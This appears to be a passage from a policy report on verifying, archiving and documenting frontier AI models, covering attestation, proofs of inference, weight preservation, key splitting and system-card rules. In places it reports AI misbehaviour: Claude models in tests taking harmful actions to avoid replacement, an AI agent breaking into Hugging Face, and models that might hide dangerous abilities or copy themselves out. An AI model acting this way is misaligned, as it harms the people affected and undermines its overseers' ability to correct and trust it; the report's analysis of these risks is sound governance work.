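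The largest model in these tests had 2.02 billion parameters. Recording the run increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the 14-day run in the previous section slowed by 19%, it would take more than two and a half extra days. That run trains a model with about a hundred times as many active parameters and uses 100,000 chips instead of two, so the slowdown could easily be different.

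The system also depends on demanding assumptions. The verifier must have the model's complete starting state, which is simple if training starts from random numbers but less reassuring if it starts from an older model with a doubtful history. More seriously, the recording program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify the part that signs the records, which they protect by obfuscating its code. The system has not had a full professional security audit. An AI coding agent given eight hours failed to produce a false record that would pass. This is some evidence of security, but a frontier developer has skilled security engineers who could spend much longer trying.

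This level of security is probably fine for a research leaderboard, but a regulator would want stronger protection for the signing program before relying on it. With that protection, the chain could also help an inspector check the amount of computation that a developer reported under a legal threshold, because it counts the updates and fingerprints the data.

### Showing which weights produced an answer

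Someone who sends a question to a company's server sees only the answer. The company could run the certified model for testers and a cheaper one for everybody else, and a correct digest of the certified weights would not reveal the switch.

One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's hardware that even the server's owner cannot read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how a customer can check what is running inside. The customer sends a fresh random number. The hardware computes a digest of the program, combines it with the random number and signs the result with a protected key. The customer then checks the signature and compares the digest with the approved one. Because the signed result includes the fresh random number, the server cannot reuse a reply from when the approved program was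 running.

The hardware has to measure the weights, the system prompt and the filters as well as the software. Otherwise the customer learns only that approved software was running an unknown model. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that already publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

Duddu and He consider it practical to run large models this way because the big cloud companies now offer suitable hardware. The main drawback is that everyone must trust the hardware manufacturer, since every signature depends on its keys. Duddu and He also don't claim security against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. Even when everything works, the signature shows only that the right model handled the request, and the answer may still be poor.

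A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the manufacturer. The company publishes a commitment to its weights and proves that an answer follows from those weights and the customer's question. In *NanoZK* (2026), which builds the proof one layer of the model at a time, the verifier checks the commitment against the model's announced identity. Without that check, a company could supply a valid proof about the wrong model.

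These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models, but they have quickly become faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes roughly 15 to 24 seconds. An older system, zkLLM, needed 30.2 picoseconds on a smaller model, and at that rate the same job would take about 16 minutes. Part of the improvement is due to a faster graphics processor. *Sable* also does not guarantee that its proofs keep the weights secret.

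*Sable* also gives a figure for a rival system called FlashProve, which does keep them secret and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token. If that rate held for the model in the previous section, which had 200 billion active parameters, proving 1,000 tokens would take 112 seconds on one high-end processor, and longer conversations would take more time per token. Nobody would pay for that on every chat message, but an auditor who picked 300 1,000-token answers a month would use only a little over nine hours of processor time, which seems affordable.

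Results vary widely with the proof system and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used ordinary processors and needed 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of text. Some systems also prove less than a customer might expect. The protocol from Liang and colleagues covers the main part of a specially designed model but takes certain correction values as given. It also assumes that the company running the model does not collude with the outside worker who checks some of the calculations.

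*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it checks only a random sample of the calculation. When a model answers a question, each of its artificial neurons takes on a value that depends on the weights and on the neurons in the layer before it. The server commits to all of these values. The verifier then chooses a random neuron in the last layer, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. At each step the server reveals the relevant weights and values, and the verifier repeats one small calculation. If the server used another model, the values will not fit the certified weights.

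On Llama-2-7B, a public model with seven billion weights, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it reveals some of the weights, which is a drawback for developers who keep their models secret. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another lightweight check, added about 1% to the running time of a ten-second calculation on a model with 13 billion parameters.

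Anchuri and colleagues' method is good at catching a company that substitutes a different model, and it could tell the chat version of Llama from its base model. It is much weaker against a company that runs the right model and then tampers with the answer. If the company alters a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a one in 4,096 chance of passing through it. This may not matter much for routine monitoring, since a company that swaps in a cheaper model to save money has to do it thousands of times. But a lawsuit over one harmful answer would call for a full proof or secure hardware.

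### One certificate and four changes

Suppose a certifier approves a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. The manifest lists the digest of the weights, the software, the system prompt and a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The developer then makes one of four changes.

| Change | Weight digest | Manifest | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Changes | Changes | Does not cover the copy until it passes a retest |
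| Light fine-tune | Changes | Changes | Ends |
| New system prompt | Stays the same | Changes | Depends on whether its terms allow the new prompt |
| Removed safety filter | Stays the same | Changes | Ends |

A sensible default would be to suspend the certificate whenever the manifest changes, unless the certificate already permits that change. The developer would then have a reason to list the changes it expects to make, and the certifier could test them in advance.

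The developer might compress the model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, which shrinks the files from two terabytes to half a terabyte. The copy will probably behave much like the original, but the certifier can't assume that it will refuse every request the original refused. A shorter set of tests, concentrating on dangerous requests, may be enough to extend the certificate to the copy. The original model keeps its certificate during this testing.

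If the developer secretly deploys the compressed copy, a digest helps only if someone can access the files. The sampled check may also fail. Anchuri and colleagues leave compressed models to future work because a dishonest server might be able to disguise cheating as rounding error. This gap matters because the most obvious reason to cheat is to save money, and a compressed model is cheaper to run.

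A light fine-tune, which is a small amount of further training, changes the digest as completely as retraining the model would. The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to its importance. In the Llama experiment, the weights of the chat and base versions differed by only about 5% on average, yet one is a chatbot and the other only continues text. The amount of computation is no better a guide, because a few hours of fine-tuning would add little to the running total that New York's threshold depends on but could teach a model to answer questions it used to refuse. The certificate should therefore be suspended until the certifier has repeated the relevant tests. The certifier could agree to a shorter procedure for minor updates, as long as the developer doesn't decide which updates are minor.

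Changing a model's system prompt doesn't change its weights, so the change appears only in the manifest. Some edits are trivial, such as correcting a product's name, but others could matter a lot, such as telling the model that every user is a qualified virologist. If every edit ended the certificate, it might last only a week, and customers would soon ignore it. The certifier could instead prohibit changes to the sentences that affect safety and let the developer rewrite the rest.

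Removing the filter may be the most dangerous of the four changes, and it leaves the weight digest unchanged. A proof of inference that covers only the model would still succeed, because the certified weights did produce the answer. A manifest that lists the filter reveals the change if somebody compares the manifest with the running system, and secure hardware is currently the most practical way to do that. The certificate should end as soon as the filter is removed. If the weights are published, users can leave the filter out, so the certifier should test the model without it from the start.

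## Storing the weights

A digest can show that a file is the model a certifier tested, but only if somebody still has the file. Developers retire models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's identifier, and requests to a retired model fail.

A developer that retires a model stops running it for customers but can keep the files, which are small enough to store easily. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2.1 terabytes. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on whether stored weights could benefit AI systems, puts the cost of storing one copy of a frontier model at less than $100 a year. That figure comes from three chatbots, but even if it is a hundred times too low, $10,000 a year is very little for a frontier developer. It is harder to decide who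 should hold the files, for how long, and who else may use them.

### Reasons to keep a model

There are at least six reasons to keep an old model, and they call for different arrangements. The arrangements in this table are suggestions, not existing law.

| Purpose | Suitable holder | Keep for | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | Government laboratory or escrow agent | As long as anyone can still sue over it, perhaps ten years | Investigators and courts, without the developer's consent |
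| Repeating a test | Independent body that can run the model | As long as people rely on the result | Testers, who see answers but not files |
| Continuing research | Developer or secure laboratory | As long as researchers ask for it | Approved researchers, some with access to the weights |
| Restoring service | Developer, with an escrow agent in reserve | A year or two after retirement | The developer or its successor |
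| Historical record | National archive or library | Permanently | Nobody at first, the public later |
| Possible interests of the model | Developer or a trustee | Indefinitely | Somebody with a duty to act for the model |

An investigator needs the exact model involved, and the developer should not hold the only copy because it may be the company under investigation. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to two of its own models, as Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reported. The company had been running them with lowered safety requirements in an internal test. An archive of only the versions customers use might not have been enough to reproduce the attack.

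Researchers often cannot repeat a published test because they have lost access to the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 256 the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers ran tests between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the 15 models they had named were unavailable. They still have the raw answers, so others can check the analysis but cannot rerun the tests.

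Storage alone would not have helped these researchers. The developers may well have kept the weights, but someone would also have had to run the model. The 2.1-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights, and somewhat more to answer questions. A library could easily afford a hard drive for the files but might struggle to pay for the chips.

Researchers who study how a model works internally need to read its weights and sometimes change them. Most customers only want time to move to another model, and *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source software, collected 3,933 code changes tied to particular retirements. A reserve copy for restoring service is therefore mainly useful if a developer collapses without notice.

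Some models are already unavailable to historians. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes two collections of machine-written text, one in English and one in Czech, that researchers built for comparison with existing collections of human writing. They mostly sampled models available only through a company's service, because they could archive models with published weights and sample them later. They could no longer sample the original GPT-3 of 2020, which they call "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have a copy, but the public has no access to it.

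The most speculative reason to store the weights is that doing so might serve the model's own interests, if it has any. *Model weight preservation* takes those possible interests seriously but doubts that storage would help. If somebody kept a person's DNA and later grew a new, happy person from it, the original person would still be dead. Weights encode a model's psychology, while DNA does not encode a human's, but the essay argues that even a perfect psychological double in another galaxy would not help a dead person.

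It is also unclear what would have the interests. If each computer running the model had them, the developer would have to keep all those computers, which the same three chatbots estimated would cost a million to a hundred million times as much as storing one copy. If each conversation had them, storing the weights would not be enough, because the weights do not contain the conversations. Such interests are a weak basis for designing an archive, though keeping a file in case these doubts are wrong costs very little.

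### What a working copy needs

The weights are useless without a description of the model's structure, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into the numbers the model reads) and software that can run the model. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, describes a project that saves the weights, structure and tokenizer in a single file. That file is enough to restore the model as long as a compatible version of the NeMo software is available, but it may not be in ten years. An archive should therefore also keep the software and every library it depends on, and should try to start the model every year or so.

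To resume training, the archive also needs the optimizer state. A common setup stores 12 extra bytes per parameter for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For 1.05 trillion parameters, that adds 12.6 terabytes and brings the total to 14.7 terabytes. Storing that much is still cheap, but the optimizer state would make the archive more useful to a thief, and an archive that exists only to investigate incidents can leave it out.

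The archive also needs the test settings so that others can repeat a test. The Kenyan project records the prompt, the decoding mode and the evaluation results for each finished model. Even a minor setting can change a result completely. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested 11 current models on the same prompt, first with a tight limit on output length and then with a generous one. Eight failed under the tight limit but gave valid output under the generous one.

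Even a developer that keeps serving a model may remove settings that a test relied on. In the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic dropped the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Anyone whose test specified a temperature now has to use an older version, which accepts only the default value for recent models. Running the stored weights directly would avoid this problem.

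An incident investigator also needs the system prompt, the filters and the tools, since the model may have caused harm only in combination with them. The developer should deposit these with the weights and the signed manifest that lists them.

### What developers have promised

The best-known promise to keep old models is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). The company promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers models that it deploys for "significant internal use" from that date on.

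Anthropic gives four reasons for storing weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In some tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes that gentler retirement practices will make this less likely. It also says models might have morally relevant preferences. Anthropic interviews a model before retiring it and records any preferences, but does not promise to act on them.

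In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise. He also quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who called two of the four reasons "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. The ordinary reasons are enough to justify an archive, so people who disagree about the welfare of AI systems can still agree to build one.

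The company calls this a small and low-cost step. A model that ran only in tests probably falls outside "significant internal use", although the Hugging Face intrusion shows that such a model can cause harm. The company does not promise to keep a specific number of copies, give outsiders a right of access or have someone independent check that the files exist.

The largest gap in the promise is that it ends if the company fails, when there may be no copy of the weights elsewhere. The weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, and an administrator acting for its creditors would probably try to sell them. A buyer could keep them, use them without the original safeguards or delete them. If a rival bought Anthropic as a going concern, lawyers could argue over whether the company's "lifetime" had ended. Mowshowitz thinks it would be practical for Anthropic to arrange for others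 to take over the weights and keep them until they are safe to release.

Storing a model is also much easier than keeping it available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chatbot can still use the model, as can programmers who apply. The company has not promised this for other models, because its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Mowshowitz explains that engineers have to keep each old model working with new systems, and that the company must either leave chips idle between occasional requests or make people wait while it loads the model. An archive could accept that delay, because somebody repeating a two-year-old test would probably be willing to wait until the next day for an answer, unlike a customer.

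In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. A company can also retire a model from one service but keep it in another. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, continued to offer it to programmers.

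Customers can't tell from any of this what happens to the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on this. *When the Model Retires* compares the two companies' policies and credits only Anthropic with a commitment to keep weights, and Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that he had seen nothing comparable from other developers. Most of them probably keep all their weights anyway because storage is so cheap, but a company that has made no commitment can delete them without telling anyone.

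### Who could hold the weights

The developer is the obvious holder of the weights. It already has the files, the chips and the engineers who know how to run the model, and it has strong commercial reasons to prevent theft. But if it is the only holder, the archive depends on the developer's survival, and the developer can refuse requests from people who might embarrass it.

A commercial escrow agent could keep the weights available if the developer fails. Software companies already deposit source code with such agents, who release it to customers if the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For frontier weights, the contract would have to name a recipient able to guard and run the model, because giving it to every customer would amount to publishing it. The agent should also test that the model runs when it receives the deposit. Otherwise, a missing component such as the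 tokenizer might go unnoticed until somebody needs the model.

A national archive or library would be a good place to keep the historical record because it is likely to outlast any AI company. Many countries already require publishers to give the national library a copy of each book, and legislators could extend that requirement to weights. But libraries are not used to guarding files that foreign intelligence services want to steal. A ransomware attack in October 2023 disabled most of the British Library's online services, some of them for many months. A library could reduce the risk by storing only an encrypted file and receiving the key after, say, 30 years, when the model would probably be harmless.

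A government laboratory with classified computers could both guard and run a dangerous model, which makes it the best place for incident investigations and for research on models that should not leave a secure building. But the same government might want the model for its own hacking operations. Developers would expect this and be reluctant to deposit their models, and foreign developers would be even more reluctant. The American testing centre would probably need much more than its $10 million a year to store every American frontier model securely.

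A public repository works only for weights that the developer has already published. It is very useful for research because anyone can download a model without asking. Popular models are also hard to lose because thousands of people have copies, but an obscure one may exist only in the repository.

No single holder suits every purpose, so an important model should have several. If the weights are secret, though, each readable copy is one more that could be stolen.

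### Splitting the key

Encryption allows many bodies to store the weights without being able to read them. Copies of the 2.1-terabyte file can then be kept in several countries, and the holders mainly have to protect the key, which is usually only 256 bits long. If only one body has the key, both the secrecy of the weights and access to them depend on that body, but if five bodies each have the whole key, a thief needs to break into only one of them.

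The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a solution in 1979. To split a key *k* among five holders so that any three can rebuild it, the developer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and draws the curve

y = k + ax + bx²

It gives each holder one point on the curve, other than the point at x = 0. Any three points determine the whole curve, and the key is its height at x = 0. With only two points, a curve still exists for every possible key, so two dishonest holders who pool their points learn nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a large prime, but the idea is the same.)

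Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share during the storage period, and the holders fail independently. Nobody can rebuild the key if three or more of the five fail, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. If a thief also has a 10% chance of stealing from any one holder, the same formula gives the probability of theft, because the thief needs three shares as well.

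| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the key | 10% | 10% |
| Each of five holders has the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any two of five can rebuild it | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Any three of five can rebuild it | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must cooperate | 41% | 0.001% |

Full copies are best for a published model, because theft does not matter. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, requiring four of five might be better than requiring three, since losing the model would be regrettable but its theft could be a disaster.

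The assumption that holders fail independently is optimistic, because five holders in one country have to obey the same courts, and five that use the same storage software share its bugs. If there is even a 2% chance that one event disables three holders, the chance of losing the key rises from 0.9% to about 2.8%. The holders should therefore be different kinds of organizations in different countries, for example the developer, an escrow agent, a library and two government laboratories.

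Splitting the key also protects the weights only until the key is used. When three holders rebuild it to run the model, the weights are readable on the computer that runs it, and whoever controls that computer could copy them. Frequent access is therefore incompatible with high security, and an archive for research will be easier to steal from than one opened only after an accident. This is another reason to keep the two archives separate.

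### When a repository changes owner

Hugging Face is the best-known public repository of models. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

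Huang promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. He does not say how long Nvidia will keep the models already there. There is no sign that it plans to delete any, and it has good reason not to, since people who download open models often buy its chips to run them. But depositors chose an independent company that will soon belong to Nvidia, and they had no say in the change. Fortune (2026) reports that the founders themselves turned down a $500 million investment in 2025 because it would have made Nvidia their largest minority shareholder.

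Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that owning the repository will also let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular and which datasets people download. An archive of secret models would have an even more sensitive log, because a list of who asked to examine which model could reveal an investigation. Deposit contracts should specify what happens to the log if the archive is sold.

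Some users have started making private copies of models. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes bloggers who urge people to save their favourite models in case Hugging Face shuts down. Its chief executive replied, "We're not going anywhere!" The article also says that the site removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, with no evidence that Nvidia was involved. The talk of a shutdown seems exaggerated, but the removal shows that a repository may delete files for ordinary reasons. An archive should not delete files without keeping a copy somewhere.

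One blogger recommends saving compressed copies with four bits per weight. These are fine for people who want to keep using a model, but they are a poor substitute for the original weights in an archive meant for repeating tests, because compression can change a model's answers.

Private copies have already proved useful. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion, the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work. Straight Arrow reports that the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run itself. The incident also shows that a repository can be a target. A break-in matters less when the weights are public, but an intruder might alter a file, and users would notice only if they checked its digest against one published elsewhere.

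Competition authorities are looking at Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, though not because of preservation. The US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that the European Commission would not normally review the deal. At least two of the companies in a merger normally need more than €250 million each in EU turnover, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. A court ruling due in December 2026 may affect whether the Commission can do so. It concerns an earlier Nvidia purchase that was also below the threshold.

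An authority that does review the deal could require Nvidia to keep deposited models for a fixed period and let libraries copy them. Libraries could copy only some of the 3 million models. A thousand models as large as the one in the example would fill 2.1 petabytes, or about 105 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which a national library could store.

### Whether to destroy a dangerous model

Anthropic's promise includes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *On model weight preservation*. Tests before release may miss dangerous abilities, because a capable model might hide them, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a launch. He imagines Anthropic learning that a model already in use is extremely good at building biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would have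 to shut the model down immediately, and keeping the weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He argues that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that because this scenario is plausible, it should not have made the promise at all.

A reader of the essay replied that the company could move the weights to a maximum-security site with no network connection, where safety researchers could study the model until a set date for permanent deletion. This answers much of the objection. The model could not copy itself out while its weights sat on a disconnected drive, and a thief would have to enter the building or recruit somebody inside. Researchers could also find out why the tests had missed the danger, which they could not do if the company had destroyed the drives. Some of the risk would return whenever they ran the model.

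Setting a date to delete the weights does not guarantee that they will be deleted. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold smallpox virus, and governments have repeatedly postponed its destruction since the 1990s to allow more research. Researchers would surely make the same case for keeping a dangerous model.

Destroying the weights also achieves less than destroying a virus would. A developer that has the data and the training code can train a similar model again, and rivals may reach the same abilities within a year or so. The danger from theft is therefore greatest in the first months, before other models have caught up and anyone has prepared defences. If the developer can isolate the weights securely, it makes sense to do so at once and decide later whether to destroy them. Häggström is right that an unconditional promise would distort that decision.

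*Model weight preservation* considers the argument that an unconditional promise might help people strike deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. But a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible, because nobody would believe that a company would keep a catastrophically dangerous model whatever happened. Häggström rejects the whole approach, arguing that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should never have deployed it.

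The developer should not decide alone whether an exception applies. A company being sued over what its model did would have a motive to call the model too dangerous to keep. The developer could promise to destroy weights only with the consent of an outside body. A split key can enforce this if the developer has only one of the five shares. Once any three holders delete their shares, nobody can read any encrypted copy again. The developer would also have to wipe its own working copies, which may be on thousands of machines if the model is in service.

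## Publishing the documentation

Few people will ever be allowed to open an archive of secret weights. Customers, journalists, researchers and most officials have to rely on what the developer writes about a model, mainly in the system card. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily, so the cards vary a lot and are hard to compare.

### What readers need

The card has to identify the model by more than its name, for example by the digest of the signed manifest. It should also state whether customers get the version that staff tested or a different one, such as a compressed copy.

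Test scores should be reported with the test conditions, because a model may do much better with ten attempts than with one, or with a tool for running code than without it. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers describe the tasks in each relevant test, how they ran and scored them, and what they did to get the model's best performance. They also attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. Five is a small sample, but it might be enough to reveal that the scoring software marked refusals as wrong answers, which would make a dangerous model look incapable.

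Readers also need to know how much the safeguards contribute. If a model gives no useful answer to 99 out of 100 requests for help with a weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or a filter may be blocking the answers. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights. The code therefore asks developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

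The card should describe known failures and the limits of the safeguards. Under the code, the developer should also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its case depends on nobody outside the company fine-tuning the model. If it later let customers fine-tune it, any reader could see that the card was out of date.

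Finally, the card should list what the developer left out and why, including important tests it did not run. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's card overstates how far outsiders can verify its claims and understates how serious some declines in safety were. The analysis found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google.

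### The legal minimum

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model above the state's computation threshold. New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes almost the same duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's legislators rewrote their law to bring it closer to California's.

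In the EU, developers can sign the code of practice or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those that sign write a fuller document, called a Model Report, and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California since January 2026, New York from 1 January 2027 | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
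| Deadline | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Public part | The transparency report, which can be part of a system card | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws; the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit | None in the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it; the public summary can omit sensitive details |
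| Retention | Five years for the unredacted information | At least ten years after market launch for documentation of the model's design, tests and safeguards |

The American reports can contain very little information. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A larger developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. Both laws define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply without reporting that its model often invents medical facts.

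Only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's office for frontier AI, DIGIT, can consider adding its own publication requirements, which could matter more than the penalties.

A developer must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes count. Neither law mentions filters in this context, so a developer could argue that removing one changes the service but not the model.

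The EU code is stricter about updates. If a deliberate change seriously weakens the developer's case for accepting the risk, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches the market. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a version number, the date and an explanation of what changed.

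The public has no right to see this documentation. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary", and can skip it for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The AI Office may therefore have a full account of a model while a hospital considering buying it has only a summary or nothing. If the model is also sold in California and exceeds the state's threshold, the hospital can at least read the report published there.

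The retention periods protect less than they seem to. Neither American law requires a developer to keep its report online or to preserve earlier versions. The five-year period applies to information the developer redacted. The EU's ten-year period covers much more, but the developer holds the documents and hands them over on request.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. It was the third edition of an index that began at Stanford in 2023. The indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and computation (34 indicators), the model and its release (30), and its use afterwards (36). They include whether the developer publishes a change log, explains how it numbers versions and discloses whether customers get a compressed copy of the model.

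The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they compiled the reports from public documents. Two people independently scored each company zero or one on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring was. OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can refuse it. It earned none for disclosing how it acquired data. Its system card mentioned public information, partners, users and human trainers, but the scorers thought the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI also scored zero on the amount of training data and on the computation used. Outsiders would need the computation figure to check a model against a legal threshold.

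The scores ran from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, with an average of 40.69. Seven of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell how much of a good test result came from memorized answers.

All 13 companies received their provisional scores and had a week to respond, though many continued to email or meet with the researchers after that. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. The replies made the Index more accurate, but they also rewarded companies that could spare staff to argue their case. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company puts in. In October 2025, one of the lead researchers took a job at Google,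 which the Index covers. The team says it had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his work.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency got worse. The comparison is shaky because they introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others harder to satisfy. The Index is therefore much better evidence that disclosure is low than that it fell by a third. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

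A high score also isn't evidence that a model is safe. A company gets a point for publishing the results of its risk tests whether they are good or bad, and nobody at the Index repeats the tests.

### A card with no safety tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a system card. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the card did not mention any pre-release safety tests. He suspected that DeepSeek had run none, but accepted that it might have run some and kept the results private.

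The card would look the same whether the company had run no tests and did not know if its model was dangerous, or had run them and found reassuring or alarming results. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be, and its developer could not recall the weights once it had published them.

A standard form with compulsory questions would help. If it asked whether the developer had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, the developer would have to answer yes, answer no or visibly refuse. Existing rules already require an answer on one subject, the use of outside evaluators. Large developers in California and New York must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and signatories of the EU code that used none must explain why.

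The form should also ask for the names of any outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that xAI, in its survey response, reported commissioning outside tests but did not name the evaluators. Without those names, outsiders could not ask the evaluators what they had found.

### Late, missing and altered documents

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until April. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Journalists noticed both cases because the companies were famous. A public list of each model's release date and the date of its first card would automatically reveal late and missing cards.

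Silent changes are harder to notice. The clearest recent example involves a launch post rather than a system card. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared the Internet Archive's launch-day copies of OpenAI's post about GPT-6 Astra. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., and another from 3:11 p.m. both gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m., after OpenAI had announced the post on social media, that rate and four other results had changed.

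OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That may well be true, but a few percentage points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. A version history would have preserved both sets of figures and the time of the change. If OpenAI had also been required to explain each correction, readers could have learned which checkpoint produced which number.

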